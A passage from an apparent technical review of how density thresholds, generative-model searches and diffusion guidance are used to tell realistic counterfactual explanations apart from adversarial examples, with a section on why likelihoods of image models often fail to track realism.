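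The density threshold ε has no meaning by itself. Recording income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds divides every density by a thousand, so researchers set ε relative to other densities. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) uses the median density of the target class's training examples. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) also uses a median. This rule is strict in one respect, since about half of the real examples would themselves be too unlikely to serve as counterfactuals.

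Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, look for counterfactuals that several equally good classifiers would accept. They expect classifiers to disagree most where data are sparse, so they compare the density of real data with that of artificial noise spread evenly over a box around the data. An input passes if the density of real data there is at least τ (tau) times that of the noise, where τ is the ratio of noise points to real ones in training. They warn that a high τ can make every counterfactual unreachable. When they set τ too low, their method took shortcuts through sparse regions and produced adversarial examples.

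A strict density threshold can require a large δ. When Artelt and Hammer computed counterfactuals for a linear classifier of wines, adding their density condition raised the median distance to the original wine from about 5 to about 50. If they had also capped the distance at 40, at least half of the wines would have had no counterfactual.

Whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance also varies between classifiers that are almost equally accurate. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) applied the same search to several classifiers, each a pretrained network with a simple linear layer on top. The search could move only a fixed distance within the network's feature space. The paper sorted the results into "supported flips", which ended near real examples of the target class, "unsupported flips", which did not, and cases in which the label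 never changed. The first two correspond roughly to counterfactuals and adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, two classifiers whose accuracy differed by one percentage point differed by 65 points in how often the search could change the label. Retraining only the linear layer from a different random starting point also changed that rate substantially, with little effect on accuracy. The absence of a counterfactual within δ therefore depends as much on where a particular classifier's boundary lies as on the person or image in question.

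### Density of all data or of the target class

The density in Vaeth and colleagues' definitions is marginal, which means that it covers all real inputs regardless of class. Artelt and Hammer had already proposed a definition based on the target class. Their counterfactual is the x′ that minimises the distance to x, subject to

h(x′) = t and p(x′, t) ≥ δ

where h is the classifier. (Their δ is the density threshold, not the distance.) They set no limit on the distance and simply take the nearest input that qualifies. There may still be none, if the classifier never gives the label t where the target class is dense.

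The joint density p(x′, t) measures how often real inputs like x′ occur and belong to class t. It equals the class's share of the data multiplied by p(x′ | t), the density within the class. If one input in a hundred belongs to the target class, the joint log-density is 4.6 nats lower than the log-density within the class, so a single threshold on the joint density would be harder to meet for rare classes. Wielopolski and colleagues, Sevellec and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues all use p(x′ | t), which avoids this.

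Tan and colleagues explain that marginal density is not enough because a dense region may belong to the original class, so a search that looks only for density can return a trivial or adversarial result. This cannot happen if the classifier makes no mistakes in dense regions, but real classifiers do. The seven types of classifier in their experiments averaged 86% accuracy at predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, and 68% at predicting which defendants would reoffend. Some of those errors are unavoidable because the classes overlap, and an input in the overlap can lie in a dense region of both classes.

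A misplaced boundary shows the difference. Suppose another classifier for the toy data uses only s and puts its boundary at 0.7 instead of 0, so that it mislabels about one in fifteen inputs from the first class. Starting from s = 1, a step of just over 0.3 changes its prediction. The new input is an ordinary member of the first class, about 1.1 nats below the peak, so with the 2-nat threshold it is a counterfactual by Vaeth and colleagues' definition. Within the second class, however, its density is about 36 nats below the peak, so it fails a class-based threshold of 2 nats. The nearest input that passes is still at s = −0.6.

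The marginal answer exposes the classifier's error by showing that a slightly lower s changes the label, but the user may take it for a genuine member of the second class. The class-based answer is a genuine member of that class, but it is the same whether the boundary is at 0.7 or at 0, so the user can't tell from it that one of these classifiers is wrong.

Van Looveren and Klaise altered an image of a handwritten five using a search that penalised images unlike digits in general. The classifier labelled the result a three, but it still looked like a five. They used a network trained to reconstruct digits of all classes to confirm that the image was closer to the fives. When they added a term that pulled the search towards typical members of another class, the search changed more pixels and produced a readable six.

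The class-based condition helps only if the class labels come from outside the classifier. Van Looveren and Klaise sort their examples by the classifier's labels, and so do Sevellec and colleagues. Among the inputs that a classifier labels t, the density at any point is the marginal density divided by the share of inputs that get that label. An exact class-based condition would therefore accept and reject the same inputs as a marginal one with a rescaled threshold, and the input just below 0.7 would pass again. In practice, using the classifier's labels matters less, because Van Looveren and Klaise aim for the average of several examples, which tends to lie well inside a class, and the classifiers in Sevellec and colleagues' experiments were 99.9% and 94.8% accurate.

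A class-based density does not compensate for a loose threshold either. With the threshold at 50 nats, it increases the distance to the nearest counterfactual in the original toy example only from 0.91 to 0.92, and the input still most likely belongs to the first class.

### No true label

The definitions of Vaeth and colleagues use only the classifier's labels, not the true labels of the original or altered input. An example can therefore be adversarial by these definitions even when the classifier labels it correctly, although most people would say that an adversarial example is one the classifier gets wrong. In the toy data, an input at s = −2 clearly belongs to the second class, and the classifier assigns it to that class. But it lies about 12 nats below the peak, so it is an adversarial example of the original at s = 1 if δ is at least 3.

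Conversely, the input just below s = 0.7 is a counterfactual even though the classifier mislabels it. The first section's loan application with two more pets is also a counterfactual if applicants with that many pets are common enough. This is because the density of real applicants does not depend on whether a feature is related to repayment.

A class-based density reflects true labels only indirectly. It measures how common an input is among members of the target class, which is evidence of the input's true class but not proof. Rare members of the class also get a low density. Tan and colleagues warn that "data support is not a perfect stand-in for legitimacy", since some meaningful cases are genuinely rare and historical data may contain few people from some groups. A creditworthy applicant from such a group could still fall below ε.

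## How are counterfactuals kept realistic, and do the measurements separate them from adversarial examples?

A density condition is useful only if a search can find inputs that meet it. The search needs a density estimator, which is a model fitted to data that estimates the density at any input, and a way to stay where that estimate is high. Some researchers use the estimate as a constraint on the search. Others use a generative model to change the search's coordinates, or have a diffusion model generate the altered input, guided by the classifier.

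### A constraint on density

Artelt and Hammer estimate the density of the target class with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of m bell-shaped components:

p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + πₘ N(x; μₘ, Σₘ)

Component j has a centre μⱼ, a covariance matrix Σⱼ that sets its width in every direction, and a weight πⱼ.

The region where this sum exceeds a threshold can consist of several separate patches. A search that starts near one patch may stop there and miss a closer point in another. This cannot happen in a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the region and the distance function are both convex, a solver quickly finds the nearest point or shows that there is none.

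Artelt and Hammer get convex regions by replacing the sum with its largest term. The largest of m positive terms is never more than their sum, so any point that passes the test with the largest term also passes it with the full mixture. The largest term is also never less than the sum divided by m, so the replacement makes the test stricter by at most a factor of m, or 2.3 nats for ten components. Requiring component j to reach the threshold then comes down to

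(x′ − μⱼ)ᵀ Σⱼ⁻¹ (x′ − μⱼ) ≤ rⱼ

where rⱼ depends on the threshold and on the component's weight and width. The left-hand side is the squared distance from the component's centre, counted in standard deviations, so the inequality describes a solid ellipsoid. Nobody knows beforehand which ellipsoid holds the nearest counterfactual, so the method solves one problem per component and keeps the closest answer.

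In the toy data from the earlier sections, the second class is a single Gaussian. With the threshold 2 nats below its peak, its ellipsoid extends 0.4 from the centre along s, but only 0.002 along each of the 100 other coordinates. The small adversarial step moved each of those coordinates by 0.0101, so it ends far outside the ellipsoid. The point in the ellipsoid nearest to the centre of the first class is at s = −0.6, the same counterfactual as before.

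The inputs that the classifier assigns to the target label must also form convex regions. Linear classifiers meet this condition, and a decision tree divides the input space into boxes that a solver can try one at a time. Deep networks generally don't meet it, and Artelt and Hammer leave them to future work.

They tested the method on five small datasets, with decision trees and with softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes. For each test example they computed one counterfactual with the density constraint and one without, both for the same randomly chosen target class. They measured distance as the sum of absolute changes. They scored density with a second estimator, a kernel density estimator, which places a small bump on every training example and adds them up. The table gives medians for some of the results.

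| Data and classifier | Log-density without / with constraint | Distance without / with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, softmax regression | −34.55 / −0.75 | 1.80 / 4.06 |
| Handwritten digits, softmax regression | −164.03 / −112.40 | 36.74 / 110.10 |
| Breast cancer, softmax regression | −46.52 / −27.0 | 33.26 / 81.47 |
| House prices, softmax regression | −39.51 / −38.12 | 5.0 / 9.54 |
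| Breast cancer, decision tree | −43.44 / −25.55 | 0.01 / 22.27 |
| House prices, decision tree | −40.49 / −37.84 | 0.01 / 14.92 |

The constraint increased both density and distance on every dataset and for both classifiers. The digits give the clearest support for density as a dividing line. Without the constraint, most results looked like adversarial examples: Artelt and Hammer could still recognise the original digit but not the requested one. With it, most looked like the requested digit but were three times as far from the original. The constrained digits were also almost the same for both classifiers, which fits a theorem in the paper that a classifier no longer affects the solution if it is accurate enough.

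The other rows are harder to interpret. For house prices with softmax regression, the median density rose only about fourfold, while the distance nearly doubled. With decision trees, the median unconstrained counterfactual was just 0.01 away from a real record, so it was presumably about as realistic as that record. It could still get a low score because Artelt and Hammer fitted a separate density estimator to each class, and a real member of one class can be very improbable as a member of another. For the trees, the constraint probably did more to move cases into the target class than to make unrealistic cases realistic. The results also include no scores for real members of the target class, so readers can't tell whether −112.40 is normal for a digit.

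### Searching a generative model's latent space

Images need a richer density estimator than a mixture with a few components, and most image classifiers are deep networks. REVISE, a method from *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (2019), searches over the latent codes of a variational autoencoder instead of imposing an explicit constraint. It first trains the autoencoder on the classifier's training data. The encoder compresses an input into a short latent code, and the decoder turns codes back into inputs, which REVISE gives to the classifier. Because the decoder has learned to produce outputs that resemble its training data, the search can't produce most patterns of faint noise.

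The step itself can be the same as in an attack. Goldwasser and Hooker use

z ← z + η ∇f(G(z))

where z is the code, G the decoder, f the classifier's score for the target, η the step size, and the gradient is taken with respect to z. They note that any generative model will do, as long as its codes are short and still capture an image well enough to rebuild and edit it.

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, explain mathematically why the change of coordinates matters. They mainly use a normalizing flow, an invertible network that pairs every input x with a latent point z of the same dimension. Training adjusts the flow until the latent points of real data follow a standard Gaussian distribution. A flow loses no information, and it also gives a density:

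q(x) = q_Z(z) · |det ∂z/∂x|

The first factor is the Gaussian density at the latent point, and the second is how much the map from inputs to latent points stretches volume there.

Let J be the matrix that describes how far each input value moves when each latent value changes. An ordinary attack moves the input by η∇f, while a small latent step moves it by approximately η J Jᵀ ∇f, where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the input. In directions where real data barely vary, the flow squeezes a unit of latent space into a very thin layer of inputs, so the corresponding entries of J are small, and multiplying J by its transpose squares them.

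An ideal flow for the toy data shows how strong this effect is. At the centre of the first class, one unit of latent movement changes s by about 0.32 and each of the other 100 coordinates by 0.001. An ordinary attack changes all 101 coordinates equally, so s accounts for only 1/101 of the fall in the classifier's score. In latent space, the classifier's useless slopes remain, but the search hardly follows them because the squares of these factors are about 0.1 for s and 0.000001 for each of the others. As a result, s accounts for 99.9% of the fall.

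Dombrowski and colleagues prove more generally that, if the flow fits the data well, the part of the step that leaves the manifold shrinks towards zero as the layer of data around the manifold gets thinner. They prove a similar result for autoencoders and for generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generators are trained to produce outputs that a second network classifies as real, but only if the generator can produce all the real data. They also ran a test where the manifold was known exactly, a helix in three dimensions whose upper and lower halves were the two classes. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 for searches in input space and 0.01 for those in latent space.

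A point near the manifold can still have low density. Half of the toy data have positive s and half have negative s, so an ideal flow maps the middle of its Gaussian to s = 0. This midpoint has the highest density in latent space, but the corresponding input lies in the gap between the classes, where the log density is about 12 nats below its peak. The volume factor in the formula for q accounts for the difference. The gap from s = 0.6 to s = −0.6 takes up less than 0.06 units of latent space, so a search will often jump over it, but one that takes small steps and stops as soon as the label changes can end inside it. Dombrowski and colleagues reduce this risk in most of their image experiments by continuing the search until the classifier is 99% confident.

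Dombrowski and colleagues' image searches turned handwritten fours into nines, gave people blond hair, and altered healthy chest X-rays until the heart looked enlarged. On the photographs, counterfactuals and adversarial examples were about equally far from the training images in pixel distance, but the adversarial examples were farther away in latent space. The adversarial example is also farther from the original in latent space in the toy data, where the adversarial step has a length of 0.101 in input space and 101 in latent space, while the counterfactual at s = −0.6 is 1.6 from the original in input space and 0.7 in latent space.

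The latent distances come from the same flow that guided the search, so they are biased towards its counterfactuals. As a check that does not depend on the flow, Dombrowski and colleagues separately trained simpler classifiers. These assigned the new labels to counterfactuals much more often than to adversarial examples. The ten training images nearest to a counterfactual also belonged to the target class more often than those nearest to an adversarial example. Both results suggest that the counterfactuals had moved towards the target class, which density alone would not require.

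REVISE also penalises distance from the original input, while Dombrowski and colleagues leave that penalty out. When they compared the methods on photographs, the penalty kept the images more similar to the originals, but the separately trained classifier assigned the new label to fewer of them. REVISE can also have difficulty searching because a classifier's output can stay almost flat along a path through latent space and then change abruptly. *Clarity* (2022) avoids this by training a classifier directly on latent codes. That makes the search smoother, but the explanation then describes the new classifier, so it doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing one.

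Normalizing flows also suit tabular data, where they can replace Artelt and Hammer's mixture. Wielopolski and colleagues add the flow's density to the objective and follow its gradient. This lets them process many cases at once and doesn't require the density to have any particular shape. *CeFlow* (2023) averages the latent codes of each class and shifts an applicant's code along the line from one average to the other, so it needs no search. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the flow an extra input for how far a group of classifiers agree, and looks for counterfactuals whose density stays high at every permitted level of agreement. The user can change the required level without retraining the flow.

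There is some evidence that a density term helps when counterfactuals must be valid across several classifiers. When Tan and colleagues removed the term from their method, the average share of valid counterfactuals across seven classifiers fell from 90% to 82% on income data and from 66% to 50% on a small medical dataset. Evidently, some of the changes found without the term worked only on particular classifiers.

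### Guiding a diffusion model

During a diffusion model's training, Gaussian noise gradually turns each real image into static, and a network learns to reverse this in small steps. To generate an image, the model starts from pure static. At step k, it takes the noisy image xₖ and draws a slightly cleaner one from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(xₖ) and covariance Σₖ. After the last step, the result should resemble the training data.

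XAIDIFF, the method of Vaeth and colleagues, shifts the mean at every step:

μ′(xₖ) = μ(xₖ) + Σₖ ∇[ λ log p_cl(t | x̂) − ‖x̂ − x‖₁ ]

As before, x is the original image and t is the target label. x̂ is the clean image that the diffusion model estimates from xₖ in a single step. The gradient shows how to change xₖ to increase the expression in brackets.

The term μ(xₖ) is where the diffusion model would move the image without the other terms, and it pulls the image towards the data distribution. The gradient of λ log p_cl(t | x̂) pushes the image towards validity by raising the classifier's probability for the target label, and λ sets the strength of that push. The last term subtracts the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the image and the original. This keeps the result close to the original and, like Wachter and colleagues' preferred distance, favours changes to few pixels. The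 factor Σₖ scales both corrections to the size of the random variation at that step.

The classifier receives x̂ instead of xₖ because it was trained on clean images and gives unreliable gradients on noisy ones. Vaeth and colleagues also use Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step size to noisy gradients.

This update omits the density threshold ε from their definition. They rely on the diffusion model to produce realistic images, but the other two terms can pull an image away from what the model alone would produce. They acknowledge that the method has no mathematical guarantees. Artelt and Hammer's constraint is stronger in this respect because it ensures that the result reaches the threshold under the fitted mixture.

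*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) compares several earlier diffusion methods, which deal differently with the classifier's trouble with noise. DiME adds some noise to the original image and then removes it under guidance. At each guided step it runs a separate denoising process to get a clean image for the classifier, for a total of around 1,800 steps per counterfactual. DVCE makes a single pass and steadies the gradients with a second, adversarially robust classifier. Both start from a partly noised copy of the original, which preserves its overall structure. XAIDIFF starts from pure noise, so it can produce more varied results but depends on the distance term to keep them close to the original.

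ACE, from Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie's *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, is the closest to an attack. It runs a standard 50-step attack on the image, but a diffusion model adds a little noise to each version and removes it again before the classifier processes it. This filter makes the result useful as an explanation, because faint adversarial patterns tend not to survive it and the attack has to make changes that do, such as altering a mouth to remove a smile. ACE then marks the areas that changed most and restores the original image everywhere else.

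Jeanneret and colleagues judge realism with a score that compares a collection of counterfactuals with a collection of real images. They point out that unchanged pixels, which make up most of a counterfactual, dominate the usual version of this score, and they correct for this by comparing counterfactuals with originals other than their own. An invisible attack changes even less of the image, so it would probably score well too. Separating adversarial examples from counterfactuals requires a score for each image.

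### Likelihoods of single images

Vaeth and colleagues measure fidelity in extra bits per dimension. This is how many more bits per pixel value an ideal compression scheme based on their diffusion model would need for the altered image than for the original. A positive number means that the model assigns a lower likelihood to the altered image than to the original.

They used two collections of images. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, to which their counterfactuals added glasses. SportBalls is an artificial set they made, in which each picture shows three balls, chosen from five types, on a white background. Its counterfactuals had to make a classifier stop detecting a football. They also ran their method without the distance term and without the classifier term. The table gives averages over sets of 16 examples, with standard deviations in brackets.

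| Images | SportBalls: distance | SportBalls: extra bits | CelebA: distance | CelebA: extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 0.7 (0.3) | +0.3 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.1) | −0.4 (0.2) |
| Adversarial examples | 0.0 (0.0) | +0.4 (0.1) | 0.1 (0.0) | +1.1 (0.4) |
| Generated without the distance term | 1.2 (0.3) | +0.6 (0.4) | 4.7 (0.7) | +0.2 (0.4) |
| Generated without the classifier term | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.1) | 0.6 (0.1) | −0.5 (0.2) |

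On CelebA the two kinds separate clearly. The gap of 1.5 bits applies to each of 12,288 pixel values, so an average adversarial photograph would take about 18,000 more bits to store than an average counterfactual. If the scores in each group follow a rough bell curve, a counterfactual picked at random would almost never be less likely than an adversarial example picked at random. (The paper elsewhere gives −0.1 instead of −0.4 for what appear to be the same counterfactuals, which still leaves a wide gap.)

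On SportBalls the scores overlap almost completely, and no choice of ε could separate the groups of images. By the same rough calculation, a random counterfactual would be less likely than a random adversarial example about four times in ten. For images generated without the distance term, this rises to about seven times in ten, even though they show ordinary balls and the adversarial examples are pictures with added noise.

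One possible reason is that likelihood depends on an image's complexity as well as its realism, so swapping a plain ball for a patterned one can lower the likelihood. Another is that the guidance leaves small flaws in the images. The averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The clear result on CelebA also comes from a favourable test. The diffusion model that scored the images had also generated the counterfactuals. The attacks were plain gradient steps that raised the classifier's probability for the target label without discouraging improbable images. The experiment therefore shows that an attack that ignores density can produce low-density images, but it does not test attacks that try to keep density high.

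Vaeth and colleagues also varied λ for one photograph. As λ rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the distance grew from 0.37 to 0.50 and the glasses became easier to recognise, but the extra bits stayed between −0.56 and −0.51. Density and distance trade off strongly between adversarial examples and counterfactuals, but the counterfactuals for this photograph showed no clear trade-off.

### Comparisons with real examples

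A diffusion model gives only a bound on an image's likelihood. *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Shao and Kersting, 2022) instead uses sum-product networks, which build a complicated distribution by repeatedly mixing and multiplying simple ones and can calculate its density exactly. The search takes one gradient step towards the target class and a second towards higher density.

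They compared it with three other methods. Wachter and colleagues' search has no density term. CEM adds a penalty for inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly. FACE returns a training example of the target class, so its score serves as a reference value for real data, which Artelt and Hammer's results lack. The table gives average log-densities.

| Data | Wachter and colleagues | CEM | FACE (real examples) | Shao and Kersting |
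|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | −738.5 | −735.1 | −733.7 | −725.1 |
| German credit | −50.6 | −43.6 | −43.8 | −41.7 |
| Adult income | −114.2 | −97.0 | −96.3 | −96.4 |
| Bird photographs (network features) | −4,593.9 | −4,505.0 | −4,502.0 | −4,501.2 |

The search without a density term always produces the examples with the lowest density, and on the income and bird data they score well below the real examples. On the digits they score only 4.8 nats below, although Shao and Kersting describe the images as wiggly and noisy. The digits from Shao and Kersting's own method score 8.6 nats above the real ones, so if realism were judged by closeness to the density of real digits, the search without a density term would be the more realistic method.

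The gap may be small partly because the sum-product network that measured density also served as the classifier, so the searches ran against a model that already represented the data distribution. Searches against an ordinary neural network might have ended farther from that distribution. The second step also lowered the success rate on the digits, where Shao and Kersting's method reached the target label in 71% of cases and the search without a density term reached it in all of them. On the other three datasets, their method succeeded at least 98% of the time.

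Individual credit records show details that the scores don't capture. For one applicant who owned their home, the search without a density term produced someone who both rents and lives rent-free, which is impossible. Shao and Kersting's method made the same applicant 61% an owner, 22% a renter and 16% a rent-free occupant. No real applicant has such a record either, even though the shares add up to almost exactly one, as the categories do for real people, and the estimator assigns the combination a high likelihood.

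Across these studies, methods that take density into account score higher on average than searches that ignore it. This supports the claim that the two kinds of search tend to end in different places. It gives weaker support for sorting single examples by a threshold, which works only if the gap between the groups is large compared with the spread within them. Shao and Kersting report only averages, and Artelt and Hammer report only medians. Vaeth and colleagues report spreads, and the gap was large enough on one of their two collections.

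Even among methods designed for realism, the images with the highest density are not reliably the best. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) searches an autoencoder's latent space and uses a normalizing flow to estimate the density of the target class there. Its objective rewards high density and penalises distance from the original code and visible differences from the original image. On handwritten digits, the method showed the familiar trade-off between density and distance. It reached a log-density of −120.7, against −134.1 for CLARITY and −135.7 for REVISE, but at a distance of 16.0 instead of about 13.8.

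The order was different on photographs of faces, where the task was to change whether the classifier detected a smile. REVISE had the highest log-density (−1,909), followed by Lenkiewicz and colleagues' own method (−1,951) and CLARITY (−2,210). But REVISE's images were by far the worst on both of the paper's measures of image quality, and about three times as far from the originals as the other methods' images. CLARITY had the lowest density but came closest to the real photographs on the measure that compares whole collections of images. All three methods changed the classifier's answer every time, so choosing between them by density alone would have selected the one with the least realistic faces.

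## Does an estimated density measure realism?

When estimated density picks out the least realistic faces, as it did in the smile experiment, there are two possible explanations. The estimator may be wrong about where real images are dense. Or it may be right, and the true density of real images may not track what people mean by "realistic". A better estimator would fix only the first problem. Both problems affect the fidelity condition, because researchers can't calculate the true density of a photograph and have to estimate it.

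### High likelihoods for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood of unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and of house numbers from SVHN. The photographs scored 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where lower means more likely. Over 3,072 pixel values, this gives the house numbers an advantage of about 3,300 bits per image, although the training data contained nothing like them. Another Glow model, trained on greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), scored 2.96 on unseen clothing and 1.83 on handwritten digits.

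The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few outliers did not cause this. The same thing happened with a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, and averaging five Glow models did not help. Images of a single flat colour scored best, at 0.59 bits. With the CIFAR-10 model, any threshold that accepted most real photographs would also accept nearly all the house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs, with roughly the same average image but less variation around it. If the averages are equal and one ignores correlations between pixels, the unfamiliar images' advantage in average log-likelihood is roughly

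½ Σᵢ hᵢ (vᵢ − uᵢ)

where hᵢ is the curvature of the model's log-density along pixel value i, vᵢ is the variance of that value in the unfamiliar images, and uᵢ is its variance in the training images. Curvature is negative around a peak, so the images that vary less get the higher likelihood. In line with this, moving all pixels towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both collections. For the same reason, the class centre in the toy data is denser than an ordinary input.

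### Is the estimator at fault?

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, object that this explanation treats each pixel separately. A ball in the hole of a doughnut has the same centre as the doughnut and less spread in every direction, yet the two do not overlap. Just and Ghosal fitted a single Gaussian to CIFAR-10, including all the correlations between pixels. It gave the photographs an average log-density of about 5,060 and the house numbers about −199,300, which separated the two collections perfectly. So a very simple estimator can avoid the failure on this pair of collections.

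A higher likelihood on real data did not make an estimator better at detecting unfamiliar images. Researchers usually measure this by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a more unusual score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. When Just and Ghosal trained flows on the clothing pictures and tested them on digits, a small flow had an average log-likelihood of 613 on real clothing and an AUROC of 0.92. A much larger flow reached 1,749 but had an AUROC of 0.74, and a third, more flexible type of flow reached 1,906 and did no better than guessing.

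Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, give a more specific account of what image models measure. They built a PixelCNN that predicts each pixel only from neighbours at most three pixels away, so it can represent edges and textures but not whole objects. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and compared it with an ordinary PixelCNN:

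| Test images | Ordinary model (bits per dimension) | Local model (bits per dimension) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| House numbers | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Celebrity faces | 3.33 | 3.35 |

Learning from pixels beyond the small neighbourhood improved the ordinary model's score on CIFAR-10 by only 0.13 bits. The gap between photographs and house numbers was about 1 bit for the ordinary model and about 1.1 bits for the local model. The likelihood therefore depends mostly on how predictable each pixel is from its neighbours.

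This helps to explain why density scores do well against standard attacks. Faint noise makes pixels less predictable from their neighbours, so it sharply lowers an image's likelihood even though people hardly notice it. Adding a third eye to a face could lower the likelihood very little if the skin and edges were smooth. A density score can therefore detect adversarial noise without measuring realism in general.

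Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the ordinary model's likelihood by the local model's, so that common textures cancel and the score reflects larger structures. On average, the ratio ranked familiar images above unfamiliar ones for both clothing and CIFAR-10. But it may be less useful for separating adversarial examples from counterfactuals. If an attack's faint noise lowers both likelihoods by similar amounts, dividing them will also cancel the evidence of the attack.

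Another possible cause is the simple distribution from which most flows and autoencoders start. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that a continuous map cannot turn one connected cloud of points into two separate clusters without leaving a bridge between them. They trained a small flow on two clusters in a plane and tested it on points around the origin, where there were almost no data. The average log-density was −3.25 for the real points and −4.87 for the points around the origin. When the flow started from two Gaussians instead of one, the average for the points around the origin fell to −40.11. A search for a counterfactual crosses from one class to another, so an estimator that assigns too much density to the gap between them is wrong in a region the search depends on.

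The same change, giving each class its own Gaussian, helped on simple images. When Kamoi and Kobayashi trained Glow this way on only trousers and trainers, the negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits, which should be high, rose from 1,372 to 2,680. On photographs, the method needed hand-picked clusters from two classes of CIFAR-10, and even then it had little effect on Glow's scores for house numbers. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the method is hard to apply to complex data.

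The estimator may not deserve all the blame. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity for the average log-likelihood of images from a distribution Q under a model P:

average log-likelihood = −KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q)

KL measures how badly the model fits Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which is lower for simpler and more predictable images. Simple images can therefore score higher than the training data even if the model has learned the training distribution perfectly. But Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that if photographs and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers a density of zero, however simple they were. Real models do not do this, so poor fit is probably part of the explanation of the high scores. It is hard to say how large a part, because nobody knows the true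 density of CIFAR-10 photographs at a picture of a house number.

### Diffusion models and the evidence from 2025 and 2026

The problem persists beyond the models in which it was first found. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC below 0.10 for flows trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, which is far worse than guessing. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that most repairs still rely on one or a few numbers derived from the model's overall likelihood. Its method tests batches of inputs, whereas the fidelity condition must be applied to one image at a time.

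*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compares diffusion models' likelihoods with other scores on 12 pairs of image collections. Its own method, also called DUO, combines the error a diffusion model makes when it removes noise from an image with a measure of how strongly the network's intermediate layers react to small changes. It does not use likelihood. The table gives AUROC for some of the pairs, with the training collection named first.

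| Score | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | Celebrity faces / house numbers | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.753 | 0.480 | 0.584 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.944 | 0.992 | 0.462 | 0.817 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.657 | 0.897 |

Diffusion likelihoods are less inverted than flow likelihoods on the first pair, but on average they are only slightly better than guessing. All three scores poorly separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, two collections of similar everyday photographs.

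Reconstruction error does much better on average, but it can be lower for unfamiliar data than for real data. Javid and colleagues describe a case where real data lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar data lie on the plane halfway between them. With heavy noise, an input could have come from either sheet, so the model reconstructs it as roughly the average of the two. That average is near the middle plane, so it is closer to the unfamiliar points than to the real ones. An ambiguous counterfactual between two classes could get a misleadingly good score for the same reason.

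*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that better density modelling is the wrong goal for detection. In its simplest example, familiar data come from a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86, while a wrong model centred far to the left gives 0.92. The wrong model ranks larger numbers as more unusual, which works only because the unfamiliar data lie to the right, so the best detector depends on what it has to detect. The paper also reports that the Diffusion Transformer, a recent type of image generator, can "fail catastrophically" at the task.

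That wrong model works only because the unfamiliar data happen to lie to the right, so the best detector depends on which unfamiliar data it has to detect. The paper also reports that the Diffusion Transformer, a recent type of image generator, can "fail catastrophically" at the task.

Most diffusion models give only a lower bound on an image's likelihood, which adds another source of error. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, show that the gap between the bound and the likelihood grows with the network's errors around the image. The bound closely tracked other likelihood estimates for images that two CIFAR-10 models had generated themselves. Adversarial images, however, lie away from the data, where the network's errors may be larger, so the bound could make them look even less likely than the model's true likelihood would.

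Karczewski and colleagues also searched for the images that diffusion models give the highest density. They found blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a real photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Across 1,344 images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by compressed file size. The set included heavily blurred copies, which probably strengthened the correlation.

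This is also some of the most direct evidence on how density compares with human judgement. The researchers judged the images themselves, which is weaker evidence than ratings from independent viewers, but few people would call a blurred face more realistic than a sharp one. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a similar earlier result by Theis and colleagues, that high likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for images that look good.

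### The densest point is not a typical one

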